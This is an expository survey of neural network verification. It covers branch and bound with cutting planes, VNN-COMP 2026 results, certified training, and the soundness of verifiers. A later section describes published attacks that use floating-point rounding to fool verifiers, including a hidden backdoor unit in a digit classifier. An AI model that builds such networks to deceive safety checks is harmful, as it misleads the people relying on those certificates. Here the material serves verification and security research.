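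### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

Another way to handle the cases is to give them to a general-purpose solver. Mixed-integer programming extends linear programming by requiring some variables to be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input x in [l, u] and output y, one variable z records whether the ReLU is on (1) or off (0):

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ x − l·(1 − z)

These inequalities force y to equal x when z is 1 and to equal 0 when z is 0, so the solver can find the exact smallest margin. If z may also take values between 0 and 1, the inequalities describe the triangle from the previous section.

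Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound, but they rely on linear programs and slow down as networks grow. α,β-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver only for smaller networks, after tightening the range of every ReLU with bounds it computes itself.

Solvers also generate cutting planes, or cuts, which are extra linear inequalities that exclude fractional values of the z's that make the bound too low, without excluding any solution in which the z's are integers. GCP-CROWN, an earlier extension of CROWN, takes cuts from a mixed-integer solver and includes them in its fast bound calculation, again through multipliers. But on large networks, the solver may run out of time before it returns any cuts.

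Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, instead get cuts from the search itself. Their method, BICCOS, is part of α,β-CROWN. Suppose the verifier has proved the subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on, which gives the cut

z1 + z3 ≥ 1

This excludes values such as z1 = z3 = 0.4. It also excludes some real inputs, but only ones the verifier has already proved safe.

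In this form, the cut is little use in the tree that produced it. If the first split was on ReLU 1, every subproblem on the other side has z1 = 1, and the cut holds automatically. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the proof still succeeds. If having ReLU 3 off is enough by itself, the cut becomes z3 = 1, which applies throughout the tree. BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search, since a cut from one tree is valid in all the others.

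Unlike nnenum, BICCOS explores the tree level by level, because subproblems near the top involve fewer splits and so give more general cuts. Zhou and colleagues compared it with two other versions of α,β-CROWN on 200 problems from each of two collections of colour photographs:

| Collection | β-CROWN | With cuts from a solver | With BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
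| Tiny ImageNet | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |

The solver's cuts didn't help on these large networks, and BICCOS helped a little. BICCOS did best on a smaller CIFAR-10 network trained on attacked images, where it raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 54.5%. The upper limit, found by attacking the network, was 65%.

### Remembering what failed

Programs that solve logic problems such as 3-SAT have long used a similar idea. When a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, the program records a rule, called a conflict, that forbids that combination from then on. NeuralSAT applies this to neural networks, where the choices are whether each ReLU is on or off, and uses a bound calculation to detect contradictions. Its developers later added restarts, which begin the search again but keep the recorded conflicts. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition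 (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) attributes a significant improvement to restarts, parallel search and better handling of stable ReLUs.

A conflict is more useful if it involves few ReLUs. BICCOS finds such conflicts by trial and error, while *PICID* (2025) extracts them from the proof of a contradiction. PICID records only the splits that the proof used, so each conflict comes with its own short proof.

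A verifier can also reuse conflicts from one problem in the next. To find the largest radius at which a network is robust, a verifier typically tests a series of radii around the same image, and most tools start afresh each time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conflicts instead. If no counterexample in a region has a certain combination of ReLU states, then none in a smaller region inside it does either.

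On the example network, a verifier that starts at ε = 0.55 finds a counterexample with h2 positive. If it also checks the other case, it proves that the margin is at least 0.4 whenever h2 is at most 0. This bound still holds at ε = 0.45, so the verifier only has to check the case with h2 positive there. A proof for a smaller ε can't be reused for a larger one, because the larger region contains inputs that the proof did not cover.

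Elsaleh and colleagues added this to Marabou, with a logic solver to manage the conflicts. At each point in the tree, the logic solver checks whether the current states break a recorded rule and works out any states that the rules force. For example, if ReLUs 1 and 3 cannot both be off, switching ReLU 1 off forces ReLU 3 on. The method made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on three kinds of task, including finding the largest robust radius. It cannot speed up the first problem in a series because there is nothing to reuse yet.

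Clip-and-Verify, a further addition to α,β-CROWN, shrinks each subproblem by removing parts that cannot contain a counterexample and tightening the ReLU ranges in what is left. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that it more than halved both problem size and running time on networks that certify the stability of a control system. Those networks have only a few inputs, so the savings may be smaller for images.

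## How much can be verified today, and how does training change it?

The leading verifiers can settle most benchmark problems. However, many of those problems involve small networks, and many of the image classifiers were trained to be easier to verify.

The broadest evidence comes from VNN-COMP 2026, where Ladner and colleagues ran 13 verifiers on rented machines of equal cost. Ten used a machine with a graphics processor, and three used one with 64 processor cores. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The average time limit in a set ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes.

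A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout earned none. The organisers then scaled the scores on each set to give the best tool 100, so a set of 12 problems counted as much as one of 1,080. α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2,279.

| Tool | Place | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
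| Vibecheck | 2 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic baseline tool. It runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with adjusted slopes, and returns no answer if none of these settles the problem. It never splits a problem into cases. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods of the winning tools matter mostly for proofs.

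Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool from Anthropic. It combines many of the methods described above, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and adjustable slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver that may be new. It solved 98% as many problems as α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. An older tool from Bak's group, nnenum, solved 1,378 problems.

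The 2025 competition ranked seven tools on 16 sets, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so the totals for the two years are not comparable. Progress is easier to see on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. Verifying these problems originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem.

### Image classifiers are harder

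The totals overstate how well verifiers perform on image robustness, because almost a third of the problems come from one set about classifying sentences, where each network has only 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants). Other sets concern power grids, database lookups and control systems.

Seven sets ask whether an image classifier keeps its label under small pixel changes. α,β-CROWN solved 704 of these 903 problems, or 78%. It solved all but 10 of the other 2,470, some of which also involve images, for example in object detection. Its results on the seven sets were:

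| Problem set | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
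| Hard cases from certified training | Not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The people who proposed these sets often filtered the images first, so these percentages don't measure the share of ordinary test images a verifier can handle. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they dropped images that plain CROWN could verify. For the transformers, they also dropped every image on which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. This filtering makes strong tools easier to compare, because it removes easy problems that all of them would solve.

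It also makes false proofs harder to notice. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. If some of those regions do contain counterexamples, a long attack had already missed them. Ladner and colleagues warn that this set may not expose unsound verifiers.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems about VGG16, an image classifier that takes 150,528 input values. Some of these problems let only one pixel change, and others let every pixel change. When few pixels can change, most of the ReLUs may stay stable, however many there are.

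The vision transformers have less than a thousandth as many parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved at a radius of only 1/255. Transformers, the basis of most language models, multiply computed values together and use curved functions as well as ReLUs, so verifiers have more kinds of operation to approximate. The competition's transformers were tiny by ordinary standards, with two or three layers, and classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

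### Why ordinary training makes verification hard

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the training images. For classifiers, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. If m1 to mk are the margins over the k rival classes, the loss on one image is

loss = log(1 + e^(−m1) + … + e^(−mk))

Large positive margins bring it close to zero.

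This loss depends only on the network's scores for the training images themselves. It doesn't discourage large positive and negative effects that cancel, even though interval propagation adds their sizes, or ReLUs that become unstable when the image changes slightly.

Adversarial training, which replaces each training image with the worst nearby image that an attack can find, is a partial remedy. It usually makes a network much harder to attack, but verifiers still can't prove most of the resulting networks robust in a reasonable time (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). The attack supplies one bad input at a time, so training on these inputs does little to tighten the verifier's bounds, which have to cover the whole region around each image.

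### Training on interval bounds

Certified training puts a verifier inside the training process. In the simplest version, interval propagation computes a lower bound b on each margin over the whole perturbation region, and these bounds replace the margins in the loss:

interval loss = log(1 + e^(−b1) + … + e^(−bk))

No margin in the region can fall below its lower bound, so the interval loss is at least as high as the ordinary loss on any input in the region. Reducing the interval loss raises the bounds, which makes it easier to prove the network robust there.

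The example network has one rival class. At ε = 0.3 its losses are:

| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the original image | 1 | 0.31 |
| True smallest in the region | 0.4 | 0.51 |
| Interval lower bound | −0.2 | 0.80 |

Training could reduce the interval loss by shrinking the weights on x1. Suppose both of them change from 1 to w:

h1 = w·x1 + x2 and h2 = w·x1 − x2

For w between 0.5 and 1, the interval bound at this radius is 0.4 − 0.6·w. At w = 0.5 it rises to 0.1, which is enough to prove the region robust, and the loss falls to 0.64. The true smallest margin is still 0.4, because x1 cancels when both ReLUs are on. Halving the weights raises the largest radius that intervals can verify from 0.25 to about 0.33, while the true robust radius stays at 0.5.

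However, a smaller w reduces the margin for inputs where h2 is negative, because the margin there is w·x1 + x2. In a real network, the weights that make intervals wide may also be the ones that distinguish similar classes. This is one way certified training can lower accuracy on unchanged images.

Intervals in an untrained network can be so wide that the interval loss is of little use for training. Researchers therefore start with a radius of zero and increase it gradually. Gowal and colleagues also started with the ordinary loss and gradually shifted towards the interval loss. Later researchers dropped that shift, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* finds that restoring it considerably improves the results of older methods.

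### Mixing attacks with intervals

An attack gives a loss no higher than the true worst case, and intervals give one no lower. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed a method called MTL-IBP that takes a weighted average of the two:

loss = (1 − α)·(attack loss) + α·(interval loss)

This α is unrelated to the slopes in α,β-CROWN. On the example network at ε = 0.3, an attack can find the true smallest margin, so the attack loss is 0.51. With α = 0.5, the combined loss is 0.66.

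When α is close to 0, the method is almost the same as adversarial training, and the resulting networks are hard to verify. Raising α toward 1 makes the networks verifiable with intervals, but they make more mistakes on unchanged images. The best α depends partly on which verifier will check the finished network. A verifier that can split ReLUs can work with looser bounds, which allows a smaller α and better accuracy.

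SABR, an earlier method, makes a similar compromise by propagating intervals from a smaller box around the image that the attack found. Since this box leaves out most of the region, the loss may be lower than the true worst case. Such an underestimate would make a verifier unsound, but it is harmless in training because a sound verifier checks the whole region afterwards.

De Palma and colleagues found that, with both MTL-IBP and SABR, the mixture closest to the true worst-case loss did not necessarily produce the best network. Performance seemed to depend instead on having a setting that could move smoothly between the attack loss and the interval loss and be tuned for each task.

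### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Zonotopes usually give tighter bounds than intervals, and they can be used in training as well. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) encloses the inputs around each training image in a zonotope and propagates it through the network. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with the scores at one point, whereas set-based training computes this for the whole output zonotope. This gives a set of gradients, which the method also uses to make the output zonotope smaller.

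For the example network at ε = 0.3, the zonotope bounds the margin to within 0.646 of its centre, 0.996, so the margin is at least 0.35. Training can raise this lower bound by increasing the centre or shrinking the coefficients.

However, training with tighter bounds often produces worse networks. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) proves that tighter bounds would never hurt if training always found the best possible weights. In the paper's experiments, though, training with hBox, which is strictly tighter than intervals, gave networks with lower certified robustness than training with intervals. According to *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024), training with intervals also gives higher certified and standard accuracy than training with DeepPoly.

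The likely reason is that training follows gradients, which are only useful if the loss changes smoothly as the weights change. DeepPoly's bounds can jump, because its lower line for an unstable ReLU always has a slope of either 0 or 1. Suppose the margin is

ReLU(x) − 0.2·x + 0.1

and x lies in [−1, u], where u depends on the weights. If u rises from 0.99 to 1.01, DeepPoly's slope switches from 0 to 1 and its lower bound on the margin falls from about −0.1 to −0.7. The interval bound hardly moves, staying at about −0.1. (DeepPoly is usually tighter than intervals, but not here once the slope has switched.) The gradient just before the switch gives no warning of the jump.

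Tighter bounds also tend to be more sensitive to small changes in the weights, so training probably has more poor solutions to get stuck in. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss, which averages out such jumps. Intervals remain the usual choice, though, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes them as central to all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

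### What certified training achieves

For the competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of unchanged test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy also requires a proof of robustness at the stated radius. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives an upper bound on the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust.

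| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
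| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

Training networks to be verifiable makes them much less accurate. Ordinarily trained networks classify well over 90% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas the networks trained for a radius of 8/255 classify fewer than 60% correctly.

At 8/255, the verifier is no longer the main obstacle. It reached an answer on almost 99% of the images, and a perfect verifier could add at most 1.34 percentage points to the better result. The network classifies about 20% of the images correctly but has a counterexample for them within the radius, and only a different network could do better on those images.

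The verifier matters more at 2/255. The wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but it might be more robust, because α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its images. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 checks timed out, using more than 830 hours of computing without giving an answer.

Longer time limits help less than one might expect. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced the total verification time for one group of MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours without changing the ranking of the best networks.

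The same work compares training methods after an automated search for good settings, which included the learning rate, the training radius and the balance between losses. A selection of its results shows how much MTL-IBP improves on intervals alone:

| Images and radius | Intervals alone: standard | Intervals alone: certified | MTL-IBP: standard | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.18% | 55.99% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
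| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.98% | 35.35% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 32.12% | 21.60% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

At the two smaller radii, MTL-IBP is clearly better on both measures. At 8/255 it raises standard accuracy a little, but certified accuracy has barely improved since researchers began training with intervals. On MNIST digits at a radius of 0.3, training with intervals alone reaches 98.52% standard and 94.00% certified accuracy, and newer methods do almost no better.

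These figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose the settings using results on the test images, as is common in the field. When they instead used separate CIFAR-10 images to choose the settings, the test results were worse at both radii.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly even after an attack has tried to change its answer. A sound certified accuracy can't exceed it, and the true robust accuracy lies somewhere between the two. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* measured both on CIFAR-10 networks that its authors retrained with previously published settings. Here the certified figures come from CROWN alone, without splitting:

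| Training | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 2/255 | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| Intervals alone | 8/255 | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% |

At 2/255, the MTL-IBP network is much more accurate under attack than the one trained on intervals alone, but CROWN certifies it on fewer inputs. Its accuracy under attack is almost 19 points higher than its CROWN-certified accuracy, mostly because CROWN's bounds are loose. With the same settings, De Palma and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.24% by using a verifier that splits ReLUs, which would leave a gap of five to six points.

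The remaining images may be robust even though the verifier couldn't prove it, or they may have counterexamples that the attack missed. Running both the verifier and the attack for longer would leave fewer images undecided. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN left very few.

The gap is larger between the best certified networks and networks trained only to resist attacks. De Palma reports that the latter are still significantly more accurate, both on unchanged images and under attack. In 2023, De Palma and colleagues cited a best accuracy under attack of 57.70% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a radius of 4/255. The best verified accuracy they cited was 9.54%, on shrunken images and at the much easier radius of 1/255.

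This second gap mostly reflects what people give up in training to make verification possible. Because it compares different networks, it doesn't measure how much of any one network's robustness a verifier fails to prove. The attack figures may also be too high. Verifiers can't handle most of these networks, so nobody knows how many of the images that survive an attack are truly robust.

De Palma tries to narrow the gap by using an attack-resistant network as a teacher. A second network of the same design, the student, goes through certified training with an extra loss term. This term penalises differences between the student's last hidden layer, both under attack and over the whole region, and the teacher's values for the unchanged image. The students balanced standard and certified accuracy better than networks trained without a teacher, and had much higher certified accuracy than the teachers.

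### Larger networks

The largest networks with useful certificates rely on a different method, which does not pass sets through the layers. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of scores by at most K·d. If both distances are straight-line distances, no margin can change by more than √2·K·d. A network is therefore robust at radius ε if every margin at the original image exceeds

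√2·K·ε

Once K is known, checking an image takes a single run of the network, with no splitting. The hard part is training an accurate network with a small K. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this approach to networks with billions of parameters and improves on earlier certified results for ImageNet by 8% at radius 1 and 3% at radius 36/255. Its certified accuracy rose as the networks became deeper or wider.

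These radii are straight-line distances, so they aren't comparable with the ones above. For an image with 150,528 values, changing every value by r moves the image a straight-line distance of about 388·r. A certificate at radius 1 therefore covers all changes of up to about 0.66/255 per value, which is less than one brightness step. It also covers larger changes to a few pixels, as long as the straight-line distance stays below 1.

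Another option is to accept a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. NNV and its successor n2v include a statistical method that provides one and can handle larger networks and inputs than their exact methods can.

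## Can the verifier itself be wrong?

Verifiers sometimes declare a region robust although it contains a counterexample, even when they use a method that is sound on paper. A soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic and a program that carries out the method correctly. Real tools can fall short of this in three ways:

- The verifier rounds its own calculations, so a lower bound on the margin can come out slightly too high.
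- The deployed network also rounds, so it does not compute quite the same function that the verifier analysed.
- The verifier's code contains a mistake.

### Why the order of additions matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format, which many networks use, keeps about 7, and the 64-bit format keeps about 16. The computer rounds any result that needs more digits.

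Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits, and a network scores class 1 as 1000 + 1 − 1000 and class 2 as 0.5. The exact score for class 1 is 1, so class 1 should win. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds 1001 to 1000, then subtracts 1000 and gets 0, so class 2 wins. If it cancels the two 1000s first, it gets 1, and class 1 wins.

Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and some fast methods for convolutional layers rearrange the arithmetic altogether. Because these changes affect rounding, the same trained network can compute slightly different functions on different systems.

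The differences are normally tiny, so they matter only where the margin is close to zero. On the example network, the smallest margin is close to zero when ε is just below the true limit of 0.5. At ε = 0.49999999, it is 0.00000002, so the network is robust in exact arithmetic. The region includes the input (1, 0.00000002), where the exact scores are 1.00000002 and 0.99999998. In the 32-bit format, both scores round to 1 and the classes tie. A verifier could therefore correctly prove that the exact network is robust in this region, but the proof would not hold for the network that runs.

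### Attacks that exploit rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and started from test images that it had declared robust. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken the image until the verifier's answer is about to change. The search stops when a further reduction in brightness of less than one part in ten million would change it.
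2. Use the verifier to find the input in the region with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Change small patches of that input at random, by at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and keep any change that lowers the margin on the real program.

They tested 32 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, running the same network five ways in the PyTorch software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample inside a region that MIPVerify had declared robust. The attack succeeded in 32 of 64 cases with Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the other four.

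The attack's success rate does not measure how often rounding affects ordinary images, because the attack moves each image to the edge of what the verifier accepts. Loose bounds also gave some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust, but none of the darkened ones.

Jia and Rinard warn that adding a safety margin, for example by verifying at radius 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, guarantees nothing if an attacker can design the network. They built a network that CROWN declared robust, then found counterexamples for all five ways of running the network. The scores differed only very slightly, but a final layer that multiplied them by ten million would make the difference look normal.

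*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) uses the same trick as the three-digit example to produce a much larger error. One unit in its network adds ω, −ω and 1, where ω is at least 2^54, or about 18 quadrillion. In the 64-bit format, the 1 disappears if the computer adds it to ω before subtracting ω. When the network runs, it adds the 1 last, so the unit works as intended and part of the input range belongs to a second class.

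MIPVerify passes the problem to a general-purpose solver, and users have little control over the order of the solver's calculations. Zombori and colleagues tried three solvers and 8,500 combinations of settings. Every time, MIPVerify reported that the whole input range belonged to one class.

A weight of 18 quadrillion would look suspicious, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the weights need to average only about 2.1. At the smallest ω, more than 92% of these networks fooled the verifier with all three solvers, and at larger values all of them did.

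An attacker could attach such a network to an ordinary digit classifier as a backdoor. In Zombori and colleagues' design, a top-left pixel brighter than 0.05 triggers the backdoor. That pixel is black in every MNIST image. The verifier would detect only the original classifier's behaviour. Very small changes to the weights defeat this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

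In that attack, the verifier is wrong about the network as computed in exact arithmetic. An attacker can also design a network that is harmless in exact arithmetic but switches its classes on a computer that uses a particular precision or order of additions. In the three-digit example, the network outputs class 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier with no rounding errors would approve it, but the computer that adds from left to right would still output class 2.

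### Rounding outwards

The standard remedy for the verifier's rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit computer, 1001 lies between 1000 and 1010, so the first addition gives the interval [1000, 1010]. Subtracting 1000 gives [0, 10], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the 0 that ordinary rounding produces, so the verifier would not declare class 1 the winner.

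But if the verifier adds in the other order, it gets [1, 1]. This interval is correct for the network in exact arithmetic, but it excludes the 0 that a computer adding from left to right would produce. To cover the deployed network too, the analysis has to account for how that network does its arithmetic.

According to Jia and Rinard, DeepZ and DeepPoly account for rounding in networks that compute each weighted sum directly. Switching to Winograd convolution or a less precise number format would invalidate the guarantee or require a new analysis. They recommend that developers state which ways of running a network their results cover.

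Outward rounding can be slow, partly because the processor must keep switching between rounding down and rounding up. PyRAT offers it only on ordinary processors, because the library it uses on graphics processors does not let programs choose the rounding direction. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) introduced JET, a solver that rounds outwards on both kinds of processor. JET splits the input region into boxes, uses intervals to discard boxes that cannot contain a counterexample, and runs the network at the midpoint of each remaining box.

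They compared five tools on nine of the SAT ReLU problems, whose networks are made from logical formulas, with five minutes for each problem. They switched off the initial attacks to test the verification methods alone.

| Tool | Hardware | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | Both | 8 | 0 |
| Marabou | Ordinary processor | 6 | 0 |
| JET | Both | 2 | 0 |
| PyRAT, rounding outwards | Ordinary processor | 1 | 0 |
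| PyRAT | Graphics processor | 1 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | Ordinary processor | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | Graphics processor | 0 | 1 |

All the wrong answers were false proofs. JET made no errors, but it gave only two answers, both counterexamples, and proved nothing within the time limit. It uses plain intervals, so loose bounds may have limited it as much as its careful rounding did.

These problems are also unusually sensitive to rounding. An input that satisfies the formula gives outputs of exactly 1 and 0, which are the limits in the specification, so even a tiny rounding error can exclude it. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, but nine problems are too few to rule out programming errors. α,β-CROWN solved the whole set correctly in the competition, where its settings included attacks and a mixed-integer solver. If an attack finds a counterexample first, the verification method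 doesn't run, and a flaw in it can go unnoticed.

### Removing the rounding error

A verifier could instead use exact fractions throughout. Jia and Rinard expected this to be too slow for neural networks, and the verifier's result would apply only to a deployed network that also calculated exactly.

Jia and Rinard also describe restricting the network to a grid of values. If every activation and every weight is a multiple of 0.1, for instance, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.01. As long as the rounding error stays below 0.005, rounding the result to the nearest 0.01 recovers the exact sum. All computers then get the same result, whatever order they add in. The network has to be trained to work with such coarse values, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, researchers had studied how to train and verify these networks much less than they had for ordinary ones.

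### Testing verifiers on known answers

A verifier that does its arithmetic carefully can still be wrong if its code contains a mistake. False counterexamples are easy to spot by running the network on them. A false proof looks just like a real one, so developers need test problems whose answers they already know, such as the SAT ReLU problems and SoundnessBench, the collection of networks with planted counterexamples.

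The planted counterexamples need to be hard to find. Otherwise a verifier's initial attack would find them, and the test would never reach the code that computes bounds. Zhou and colleagues also designed the test so that organisers can keep the counterexamples' locations secret from verifier developers. The test exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

Every SoundnessBench problem in the 2025 competition had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably came from a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues note. The 2026 version seems to include some robust regions too, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs.

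A verifier can also test itself while it runs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the values inside the network fall within the bounds it has computed. A value outside its bounds reveals an error, but the samples can miss some errors.

### What counts as a counterexample

Rounding also makes verification competitions harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by no more than a small tolerance, but this changes the property being checked. On the example network at ε = 0.49995, x2 is at least 0.00005 and the network is robust. The input (1, −0.00002) gets the wrong class and lies just 0.00007 outside the region. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the judges would accept it as a counterexample, although another tool could correctly prove the region robust.

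Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must meet the original limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves, using a fixed version of the software. If the resulting output also meets the specification exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that reported a proof loses points. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for it.

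The rule makes the results reproducible, but it settles borderline cases only for that one way of running the network. The organisers acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may be valid on one system but not on another.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

Eight of the 13 tools had at least one incorrect result in the main track:

| Tool | Proofs credited | Counterexamples credited | Incorrect results | Where most of them arose |
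|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | Sentence classification (661) |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | Sentence classification (86) |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | Sentence classification (54) |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU (14) |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Shifted digit images (7) |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | Image generation (2) |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU (1) |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench (1) |

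The count of incorrect results includes missing and invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples and contributed to the tool's poor result. On the sentence problems, Agate had 661 incorrect results and no accepted counterexamples, while the two best tools each found 662 counterexamples. Most of Agate's errors there were probably correct answers with faulty counterexamples.

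The count can also miss false proofs, because a reported proof counts as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples and a search for extreme values, and reports a proof if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet it received credit for 204 proofs and only two of its results were counted as incorrect.

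The other five tools had no recorded errors. They include PyRAT and Vibecheck, which was built with an AI coding assistant. Their clean records are encouraging but do not prove that the tools are sound. The organisers plan to explore using known answers in the scoring, which would catch a false proof even if no tool found the counterexample.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also back each positive result with a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the example network at ε = 0.45, the proof could split on the sign of h2 as before and derive a contradiction in each case. If h2 is at least 0, a counterexample must satisfy 2·x2 ≤ 0, but doubling the limit x2 ≥ 0.05 gives 2·x2 ≥ 0.1. If h2 is at most 0, a counterexample must satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 0, but adding the limits x1 ≥ 0.55 and x2 ≥ 0.05 gives x1 + x2 ≥ 0.6.

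The proof lists the two cases and the number by which to multiply each inequality. The checker confirms that the cases cover every possibility, then multiplies the inequalities and adds them. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split or found the multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite set of linear inequalities has no solution.

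Marabou can produce proofs of this kind. Its original checker was part of Marabou, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the result is only as reliable as the checker. The paper recommends functional programming languages, in which developers can write a precise checker and prove it correct. Exact arithmetic makes the checker slower, so developers may want several versions that balance precision and speed differently. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a checker for Marabou's proofs that is the first in neural network verification to be formally verified itself.

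The proofs can be large because a verifier records many intermediate facts that may be needed later. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes the facts that are not used in the final argument. Its best method reduced average proof size by 37% to 82% and average checking time by 30% to 88%.

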